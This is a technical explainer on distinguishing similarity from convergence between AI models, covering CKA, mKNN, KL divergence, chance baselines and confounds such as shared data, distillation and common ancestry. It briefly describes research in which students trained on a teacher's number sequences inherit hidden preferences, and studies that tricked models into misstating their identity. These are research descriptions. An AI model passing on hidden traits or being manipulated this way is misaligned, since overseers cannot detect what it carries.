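# Telling convergence from similarity when comparing independently trained AI models

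## What similarity and convergence mean for a pair of models

The similarity of two AI models is how close they are at one moment on a stated measure, such as the meaning of their answers or the numbers they compute internally. Convergence is a decrease in the distance between them along a stated axis, such as time. Neither implies the other, because two models can be nearly identical without ever having moved closer together, or still be very different after moving a long way toward each other.

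Similarity is much easier to measure than convergence. Anyone can ask two chatbots the same question today and compare the answers. Showing that the chatbots have converged also requires a comparison of their earlier versions, made in the same way.

Points on a line can illustrate the difference. Suppose model A moves from 0 to 3 while model B moves from 4 to 7. Both move by 3 in the same direction, so they end 4 apart, just as they started. Now suppose A again moves from 0 to 3, but B moves from 10 to 7. This time the models converge, because the distance between them falls from 10 to 4. Someone who looks only at the final positions can't distinguish the two cases, since A ends at 3 and B at 7 in both.

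Other histories lead to the same two endpoints:

| History | A | B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and unchanged | stays at 3 | stays at 7 | 4, then 4 |
| Parallel movement | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 4, then 4 |
| Far and closing | 0 to 3 | 10 to 7 | 10, then 4 |
| One model moving toward a fixed other | stays at 3 | 13 to 7 | 10, then 4 |
| Close and separating | 5 to 3 | 6 to 7 | 1, then 4 |

A single measurement at the end cannot distinguish these cases. Adding a measurement at the start identifies the pairs that converged, but not whether both models moved or only one did. To determine that, one has to compare each model with its own earlier position.

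### The axis, and some real histories

A claim of convergence needs a named axis because "movement" means different things on different axes. Training changes a single model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, step by step. Researchers can save a copy at any step, called a checkpoint, and compare two models checkpoint by checkpoint. Along release dates or model size, each point is a different model, and "the families converged" means that newer (or larger) members of two families are closer to each other than older (or smaller) ones were. In a conversation, the axis is the turn number, and normally only the text given to each model grows while the parameters stay fixed.

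Comparisons over training often use two runs of the same recipe. Each run involves random choices, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so two seeds give two independent runs, but researchers should check which choices the seed actually changed. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a failure of this kind in sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a model's inner activity down into a "dictionary" of simpler features. One variant, the archetypal autoencoder, had a reputation for learning nearly the same dictionary on every run, but in the experiments behind that reputation, both runs had started from the same dictionary.

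Brzozowski and Chung plotted the distance between runs throughout training, on a scale where 0 means identical dictionaries. With the shared start, the archetypal runs stayed at zero throughout. Two ordinary autoencoders with random starts began far apart, and the distance between them fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the archetypal runs also got different random starts, their distance fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35, so they converged, but more slowly than the ordinary autoencoders. The pair with the shared start ended closest, but it is the only pair that offers no evidence of convergence. Brzozowski and Chung call similarity at the end of training "stability" and convergence from different starts "stabilization".

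Two models can also grow less alike while both improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks small language models, networks that learn to predict text, across seeds and checkpoints. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, the runs grew less alike, even though each kept getting better at the same prediction task.

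### Three things to compare

Unlike the points on a line, models have no obvious positions, and researchers have used at least three quite different objects to represent a model's position.

The most direct object is the probability distribution over text. Given some preceding text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fehlauer and colleagues compare two such distributions, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

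KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [ p(s) / q(s) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s. The result is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when p assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under q. If p splits its probability evenly between two words and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. The method requires access to the probabilities and a shared way of splitting text into tokens, which models from different developers often lack.

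Output embeddings avoid both requirements. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a separate program called a sentence encoder assigns to a text. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models and turned every response into a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each pair of models, they then averaged the straight-line distance between the two responses to each prompt. Because the same encoder processes every response, all the vectors share one coordinate system. The method needs only the models' text, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. However, a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so each response is only one draw from the distribution. Two copies of the same model would often produce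 different texts, and the measured distance between them would then be above zero.

Many studies of embeddings use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, instead of straight-line distance:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point the same way, although one is twice as long. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Both measures can mislead because the angle between vectors depends on where the origin lies. Brzozowski and Chung took the centres of clusters of activity inside a small language model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between them. After they subtracted the overall mean, the average dropped to 0.002. The vectors had shared a common offset from the origin, which accounted for nearly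 all of their apparent similarity.

The last object is the internal representation. When a model processes an input, each artificial neuron in a layer has an activation level, and the list of those levels is also a vector. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that, within one model, related inputs such as "dog" and "pet" have vectors pointing in similar directions, but that it makes no sense to compare vectors from separate networks directly. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, and their connections to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same thing with its numbers in a different order, so neuron 12 in one model has no special relation to neuron 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare the relations among inputs within each model. If "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "jellyfish" in both models, the models agree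 to that extent, even if their coordinates differ. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, divides similarity measures into functional ones, which compare outputs, and representational ones, which compare activations in intermediate layers. It cautions that each gives only a partial view. So, as Qiao and colleagues point out, outputs may become more alike while internal representations remain distinct. The claim that two models converged is therefore incomplete until we specify what converged, such as outputs or representations, and what it converged toward.

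### How one word came to cover both senses

The word "converge" had a meaning in machine learning long before anyone compared models this way. A training run converges when it settles on a solution and further steps change little. This meaning concerns only one model.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used "convergence" in a new sense in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same design from different random starts to see whether the networks would learn the same things inside. The finished networks were almost equally accurate, scoring between 58.65% and 58.84% on a standard test. Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron responded to thousands of images and looked for a neuron in another network with a correlated response. Many neurons had near-perfect counterparts, but 17% of those in the first layer and 92% of those in the fourth had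 no one-to-one match with a correlation above 0.5.

Li and colleagues called this similarity "convergent learning", and described layers as more or less "convergent" where "alike" would have done. They compared the networks only after training. It is reasonable to guess that the networks grew more alike during training, since they had different random starts, but without the distance between them at the start, the result shows only how similar they ended up. The usage has a good precedent in biology, where convergent evolution means that separate lineages independently arrived at similar features.

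Later work added claims about trends but kept the older usage. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as a level, the negative of the expected divergence between two runs at a given point, but then say that an increase in this quantity "indicates convergence", which is a change. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, write that different models "independently converge on similar ideas", but they measured how similar the answers were at one moment. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do claim a trend, that representations "are converging", though some of their evidence shows only that certain pairs of models are alike. Qiao and colleagues use the word for a decline in distance over release dates, which is a change. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports the same kind of decline but calls it "increasing homogeneity".

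Each of these uses of "convergence" is correct under its own definition, and most of the papers explain clearly enough what was measured. But a reader who sees the word in a title or abstract may mistake a high similarity score for a rising one.

### A vocabulary from speech research

Researchers who study conversation already distinguish similarity from convergence. People tend to adapt their speech to their partner's, which the field calls entrainment. *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions* (Levitan and Hirschberg, 2011) divides entrainment into proximity, convergence and synchrony. Proximity is the similarity of a feature, such as pitch or loudness, over a whole conversation. Convergence is an increase in proximity over time. Synchrony is relative coordination from turn to turn. *Measuring Entrainment in Spontaneous Code-switched Speech*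 (2023) gives the example of two speakers with different pitch ranges who raise and lower their pitch together.

Levitan and Hirschberg tested for each property separately in twelve conversations from the Columbia Games Corpus, which records people playing computer games with a curtain between them. For proximity, they asked whether speakers were closer to their partners than to people they never talked to. For convergence, they asked whether partners were closer in the second half than in the first, or whether the gap between adjacent turns shrank over time. For synchrony, they correlated the two speakers' values at adjacent turns.

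The answers differed in practice. Partners' average pitch converged between the two halves of a session, but it did not show proximity, because even in the second half partners were not significantly closer to each other than to strangers. Loudness showed proximity from early on, and then the partners moved closer still.

The terms apply to models with little change. Proximity corresponds to similarity, though Levitan and Hirschberg always judged it against a comparison group, which is a useful addition. Convergence means the same thing in both settings. Synchrony is close to parallel movement but slightly looser, because a correlation ignores the size of the steps. If B rises by 6 whenever A rises by 3, the two are in perfect synchrony, yet the distance between them can keep growing. By contrast, the pair that began 10 apart converged while moving in opposite directions. *Relationship between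 auditory and semantic entrainment using Deep Neural Networks (DNN)* (2023) applied the scheme to embeddings, measuring convergence as the correlation between turn number and the cosine distance between adjacent turns.

Even speech researchers, who have good definitions, sometimes blur the distinction. For readability, *Prosodic entrainment in dialog acts* (2018) uses "convergence" as shorthand for a static distance. Kruyt, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Prosodic Entrainment in Conversation*, use a later framework's terms, "static" and "dynamic" proximity, which are clumsier but harder to misread. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 ways of measuring coordination in text and found that only three targeted convergence, while most measured proximity.

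Litterer and colleagues also raise a problem that better terminology cannot fix. Two people may talk alike because they share a background, and that background may also be why they are talking to each other. In that case, their similarity existed before the conversation and was not caused by it.

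## Why two models can look alike from the start

Shared background is an even bigger problem for models than for people in conversation. Two chatbots may use the same type of network, train on the same web pages and then train again on answers from the same third chatbot. Researchers can also create similarity through their choice of test inputs. Starting similarity, the similarity two models already have when a comparison begins, has at least six sources, and each needs a different check.

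### Before any training

An untrained language model has no information about which tokens are more likely, so it gives them all roughly equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each gets about 0.002%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such models is close to zero, although neither has learned anything. Fehlauer and colleagues call this stage of training the initial uniform phase. One can detect it by measuring how far each model's predictions are from a uniform distribution. If both are very close to uniform, they have to be close to each other.

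Internal representations can also agree before training, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Suppose a layer has n neurons, and the weights of neuron i form a vector wᵢ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron's response to an input x is the weighted sum wᵢ · x. Now multiply each neuron's responses to two inputs, x and y, and average over the layer:

(1/n) Σ (wᵢ · x)(wᵢ · y) → x · y as n grows

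In a wide layer with random weights, the weights average out when you take the dot product of two inputs' activations, leaving roughly the dot product of the inputs themselves. A second network with a different seed has completely different activations but nearly the same dot products. Since researchers compare representations through the relations among inputs, they will find that the two networks agree even before training.

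Real networks have many layers with a nonlinear function in each, which distorts these relations. Even so, *Tensor Programs III* (2020) describes a proof, covering "all modern neural networks", that a random network's table of similarities among inputs approaches a fixed table as the network gets wider.

That table depends on the architecture, so two untrained networks with the same architecture should agree more than two with different architectures. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found this pattern in practice.

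Running untrained copies of both models on the same test inputs shows how similar the models were before training. The results vary widely. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more aligned than their untrained counterparts.

### The test inputs

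In the formula above, x · y is a property of the test set, so any two networks that preserve it will resemble each other, whatever else they do. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* how badly this can distort centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of similarity.

To compute CKA, one makes a table K for each network, in which the entry in row i and column j is the similarity between the network's vectors for inputs i and j. After centring both tables to remove any common offset, one takes the cosine similarity between them, as if each were one long vector:

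CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

Here ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. If the test set contains two nearly identical photographs, both networks will probably give them similar vectors, which raises the score.

Cui and colleagues made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained image-recognition network. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on similar images had a lower CKA, 0.95, even though they are related.

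Their correction starts with a third table, K⁰, which holds the similarities among the raw inputs. For each network, they subtract as much of K⁰ as a linear regression can explain:

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

If α is 0.5 and two photographs have a raw similarity of 0.8, the method subtracts 0.4 from the similarity the network assigns them. The resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which CKA does not allow, so Cui and colleagues remove those before computing CKA. As expected, the corrected score was higher for the related pair (0.72) than for the random pair (0.43).

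They also tested whether the correction helps to tell trained networks from random ones. They compared 50 networks trained on one image collection with a network trained on another, and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than a few did with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that deep layers may depend on the inputs in a way that simple subtraction can't capture, though the two collections also contain different classes of image, so the deep representations may in fact differ. Another drawback is that if two networks have both learned something that happens to match the raw similarities, the regression removes that too.

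Like raw similarity, categories in the test set can make two models look alike. Any competent image classifier separates dogs from cars, so competent classifiers will look alike on a test set that contains both. *Dogs aren't Cars* restricted the images to dog breeds, which removed this easy distinction and exposed disagreement between architectures. A researcher can run the same check on any test set by repeating the comparison within a single category.

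Networks can look alike even when they have all failed to learn the task. A 2026 study, *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, and two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time. It used five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic and nested brackets, and averaged the CKA scores over eight seeds. The two recurrent designs resembled each other more than either resembled the transformer. But moderate CKA between architectures persisted when all the models performed near chance, so a shared solution can't explain that similarity. The study attributes it to shared heuristics or to the structure of the data. Comparing untrained copies would help to separate these two explanations, because an untrained network has no learned heuristics.

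Usama and Chang found a related pattern when they gave 14 language models 800 reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. (Mathematics problems showed the reverse, with 0.76 on the hard ones and 0.89 on the easy ones.) CKA was also higher in the earlier layers, before a model's activations began to predict whether its answer would be right, than in later ones (0.875 versus 0.274). Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing input more than ways of reasoning. At the least, a similarity score should be reported with the models' accuracy on the same inputs.

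### Overlapping training data

Many large language models learn from the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, list GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi among the models trained on parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. To find out whether overlap causes similarity, they trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared a set fraction of their examples, from none to all. The models ranged from image classifiers to text generators. CKA generally rose as the shared fraction increased, on test data both like and unlike the training data.

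Models can share a task as well as data. In another experiment, the models in each pair trained on the same images of shapes and digits, but one learned to label the shapes and the other the digits. When the researchers made the labels overlap, for example by having both models also label colour, CKA rose again.

Because the researchers set the overlap themselves, these results are good evidence of cause and effect, at least for small models that share an architecture. They may understate the effect of similar data, since even the pairs that shared no examples trained on samples from the same collection. In the image experiments, those pairs trained on different pictures of the same classes.

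The best check is to train new pairs of models on unrelated data, but this is rarely affordable for large models. The alternative is to look for existing models that differ in one respect at a time. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, did this with 59 models, most of them built to represent molecules, materials or proteins. Two of the designs, eSEN and EqV2, predict a material's energy from the positions of its atoms. On materials similar to the training data, sharing data mattered more than sharing an architecture: eSEN models trained on a dataset called OMat24 were closer to EqV2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on a different dataset.

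On molecules very different from most of the models' training data, the result was reversed. Models clustered by architecture, and almost all of them performed poorly while representing nearly the same information. So the test inputs partly determine which source of similarity a researcher finds, and a researcher who tests models on unfamiliar inputs can mistake the effects of a shared architecture for shared knowledge.

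### Post-training and distillation

After its initial training on text prediction, a model goes through post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. Different developers may use the same example conversations at this stage. They may also use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Two students of one teacher can become alike without either training on the other's outputs.

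Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." In three open training pipelines with saved intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest shift toward the answers most common among the 105 models. However, both this study and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found signs of the shared preference before post-training.

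Distillation also makes a student model's answers measurably more like its teacher's. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), it raised the embedding similarity between the two models' answers from 0.788 to 0.862 in the Qwen family and from 0.814 to 0.874 in the Llama family. But both students scored about 0.8 before distillation, so anyone who saw only the final scores would greatly overestimate its effect.

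It is also hard to identify a model's teacher from similar text. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from several candidates by comparing their outputs. The average score was about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a problem for *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which relied partly on response similarity to conclude that most of the language models it tested were highly distilled. Its other evidence came from attempts to trick models into misstating their identity. That evidence is more specific, but a model might also pick up another model's name from chatbot transcripts on the web.

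A student can even inherit traits that its training text doesn't appear to contain. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers to favour one animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and trained students on those numbers. The students became more likely to name the animal than control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Earlier work had suggested that this happens only if teacher and student start from the same parameters, but Tang and colleagues found that it can also happen when they don't, though the effect is much weaker. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same small language model, and 0.8 points when the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data. The same kind of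 control is also the right check for distillation in general, because repeating the training with a neutral teacher shows how much similarity remains.

### A common ancestor

Two models may also descend from a single checkpoint. This is common among open models, because anyone can download one and fine-tune it. Even models of different sizes can be related. For example, Llama 3.2-3B began as a cut-down version of Llama 3.1-8B.

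Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect such relationships from the models' weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Unlike separately trained models, two models that descend from one checkpoint usually have matching neurons in the same positions, because fine-tuning adjusts the neurons without reordering them. The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then checks whether paired neurons tend to have the same position. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, even though one of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after starting from its ancestor's weights.

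Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starts were independent, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Their test therefore checks only whether the models' weights share an origin, but it requires access to those weights. When only a model's text is available, developers can use the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) to check whether the model was trained independently of their own. These tests use the order of the developer's training data and require either a lot of text or the retraining of several models.

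Models built on the same base model can still give different answers. Two DeepSeek releases in Parikh's census, v3-0324 and v3.2, share a base model, yet their most frequent answers differ in 40 of 96 categories. Rare answers are better evidence of a common origin than popular ones. "Oak" made up 95% of all the trees named, so two models both choosing it is weak evidence that they are related. Parikh found that models in the same family shared more rare answers than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict.

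### Inherited similarity and movement

Some of this similarity comes from the measurement. If untrained networks score as high as the trained models on the same inputs, the score is no evidence that the models learned anything in common. With output embeddings, the shared prompt and the sentence encoder can also make two answers look close even when their ideas differ.

Two models can be similar because they share data, a teacher or an ancestor. This similarity can matter a great deal to someone who asks one model to check the other, because both may make the same mistakes. When or how the models became alike doesn't matter for that purpose.

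Two models can be alike because they share a starting point, so similarity alone doesn't show convergence. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same checkpoint in different ways for a year. The distance between their models starts at zero and can't go lower. At the end of the year, the models may still be far more alike than two unrelated models, even though they have moved apart overall.

The inherited similarity may still come from earlier convergence. Two models with different random starts may have moved closer while training on the same web pages, but a study that begins with post-training would find them already alike. Likewise, the Qwen student moved toward its teacher during distillation, and a study that began afterwards would miss the rise from 0.788 to 0.862. Researchers would need checkpoints from before these changes to observe them.

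## Chance baselines for comparing internal representations

Two models can get a high similarity score because they share data, ancestry or test inputs, but they can also get one when they have nothing in common. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from the Swiss university EPFL, computer scientist Maria Brbić recalls that her group's work on this problem began with the question of why a measure should show any similarity between two independent random models that have never seen data. Part of the answer is arithmetic. With 1,024 test inputs, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons can have a CKA of about 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1.

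### Why activations need an indirect comparison

Suppose two models each have a layer with two neurons. Model A's activations are (2, 1) for a photograph of a cat and (1, 2) for a photograph of a dog. Model B's are (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The two cat vectors are about 3.2 apart, more than twice the distance between cat and dog in model A. Yet model B's activations are model A's rotated by a quarter turn, so the vectors have the same lengths in both models, and the dot product of cat and dog is 4 in both. If the layers had different widths, we could not subtract one model's vectors from the other's.

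A measure should therefore give the same result after a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that it should also give the same result after a uniform change of scale, but not after every invertible linear map, since such maps can stretch some directions more than others. Their main reason is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally move the inputs into any arrangement, so a measure that disregards such maps gives all these layers the same score.

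### Linear CKA and mKNN

Put the first model's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the second model to get Y. The tables of similarities among inputs from the previous section are then XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and linear CKA has a second, equivalent form:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between one neuron in the first model and one in the second. So we can read CKA either as agreement between two tables of inputs or as the total strength of the covariances between two sets of neurons.

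CKA depends mostly on the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the independent directions of variation, from a layer. They had to delete almost all of them before the layer's CKA similarity to the original fell below that of the same layer in a network trained with another seed. Two models can therefore have a high CKA and still differ in many features that vary less.

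Because CKA is insensitive to rotation, it also cannot confirm that a map correctly translates directions in model A into directions in model B. Adding a random rotation to the map ruins the translation but leaves CKA unchanged. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a more direct test on Pythia, a family of open language models: researchers change an activation in model A, use the map to make the corresponding change in model B, and compare the effects on the two outputs. A purely descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 20 cases that it should have rejected. The direct test rejected every false case and accepted the genuine map in all four configurations.

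Mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mKNN, uses much less information. For each input i, it takes the set N(i) of the k inputs closest to i in each model and counts how many the two sets share:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10 and a photograph's two sets share three members, that photograph contributes 0.3. The order and distances of the neighbours within a set don't affect this value, and neither does anything outside the set.

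Two models can share neighbours but place them at quite different relative distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, giving the vision models pictures and the language models the matching captions. It weighted each shared neighbour by how closely the two models agreed on its relative distance, so that a neighbour with a 10% mismatch counted as about 0.39 of a full match. This weighting reduced the average score to 39% of its unweighted value.

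mKNN also depends on k and on the number of inputs, n. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a small collection, an input's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it because nothing closer is available. For the same vision model and language model, mKNN at k = 10 was 0.135 among 1,024 captioned pictures but 0.008 when the neighbours came from 15 million. mKNN scores are therefore comparable only when k and n match.

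### How width raises the score

Take two layers whose activations have no relation to each other. Assume for simplicity that the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is 0, but a covariance estimated from n inputs is almost never exactly 0. Its expected square is 1/(n−1). With d_x neurons in one layer and d_y in the other, there are d_x d_y such covariances, so the expected sum of their squares is

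d_x d_y / (n−1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons in each layer, the sum is about 16,400. Each covariance is typically only about 0.03, but there are nearly 17 million of them.

To get CKA, we divide by the corresponding sum for each layer compared with itself. If both layers have width d, that sum has two parts. The d variances are each close to 1 and contribute about d. The covariances between different neurons in the same layer, roughly d² of them, contribute about d²/(n−1). For Gaussian activations, chance CKA is therefore approximately

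[d²/(n−1)] / [d + d²/(n−1)] = d / (d + n − 1)

The chance baseline for mKNN is simpler to calculate. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in model A has a probability of k/(n−1) of also being among its k nearest in model B, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n−1), whatever the width of the representations.

| Neurons per layer | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs | Chance mKNN, k = 10, 1,024 inputs |
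|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

When two layers differ in width, their chance CKA is close to the geometric mean of the chance values for two layers of the first width and two layers of the second. This follows from a formula that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) takes from earlier statistical work. A layer of 768 neurons and one of 4,096 would score about 0.59 by chance on 1,024 inputs. So if a researcher compared one small model with a series of increasingly wide ones, CKA would rise even if none of them had anything in common with the small model.

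Real neurons are correlated, and this usually lowers the chance level. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give its exact average over all possible ways of pairing one model's inputs with the other's:

√(β_x β_y) / (n−1), where β = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ are the variances along a layer's principal components. β is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 when all the neurons are perfectly correlated, and it approaches the number of neurons when they are uncorrelated and equally variable. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with a β of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05, rather than the 0.80 calculated from the number of neurons alone. Researchers therefore need to estimate chance from the activations.

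Width also inflates CKA when two models are related. Gröger and colleagues analysed pairs of layers that share part of their signal and found that even when the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. They also tested real vision models from two families on the same 1,024 images and found that the chance threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88).

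### How depth raises the score

Researchers seldom know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many compare every possible pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Suppose the chance scores of individual pairs follow a normal distribution around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of four independent scores averages about 0.11, and the best of 768 about 0.13. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, because the layers resemble each other, so the real increase is usually smaller. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds in either case, under mild conditions on the scores. For M layer pairs with average chance score μ and spread σ, the expected maximum is at most

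μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The logarithm makes the increase slow, but larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up.

### Calibration by shuffling

One can estimate both effects at once by breaking the link between the two models' inputs and measuring the similarity again. Gröger and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair on the correctly matched inputs, and take the maximum. This is the observed score.
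2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for model B, so that model A's activations for a cat may now sit beside model B's for a bridge. Use the same shuffle for all of model B's layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, at least 200 times.
5. Put the observed score and all the shuffled maxima in order, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
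6. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Anything below the threshold also becomes 0.

The last step uses the formula

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold))

If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.22, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.78, or about 0.10. The observed score is therefore about a tenth of the way from the threshold to the maximum possible score.

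Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the models. It leaves each model's activations intact, including their effective dimension and the correlations between layers. Step 2 must use the same shuffle for all layers because separate shuffles would make the scores of neighbouring layers less alike than in the observed comparison, which would tend to make the threshold too high.

The rank of the observed score also gives a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the observed score, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005. The study by You and colleagues used 500 shuffles.

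The procedure takes little compute for CKA and mKNN, because a shuffle only reorders tables the researcher has already computed. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles on a single older graphics card in 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 milliseconds for mKNN.

### Tests on synthetic data

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated random matrices. They varied the number of inputs from 128 to 4,096 and the width from 128 to 2,048, and drew the entries from both Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate was at or below the intended 5% in every setting, as expected mathematically. If the models are unrelated, the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the 201, so it lands in the top ten less than 5% of the time.

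The tests of power are more informative, because a method that never detected anything would also avoid false positives. The researchers gave both matrices a common signal, and detection rates rose quickly as they strengthened it. When the noise was much stronger than the signal, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. So a calibrated score of zero can also mean that a real relation is too weak to detect with the available inputs.

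To test the effect of depth, they built pairs of artificial models from pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers each. The raw maximum over layer pairs increased with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. When they instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with depth, which is why step 3 recomputes the maximum for every shuffle.

The 95th percentile is partly a convention. Subtracting the average shuffled score instead still brought unrelated data to the right baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores worked less well, because the distribution can be lopsided when a measure has a fixed maximum.

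### Debiased CKA

An older correction, which applies only to CKA, needs no shuffling. It addresses a bias caused by the diagonal of each similarity table, which holds every input's similarity to itself. In a wide layer of random activations, different inputs have nearly perpendicular vectors, so the diagonal entries are much larger than the others. Two such tables therefore look alike no matter how one pairs the inputs.

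Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. First set it to zero in each table K, then recentre the remaining entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n−2) − rⱼ/(n−2) + t/((n−1)(n−2))

Here rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between the two corrected tables. It can range from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated representations.

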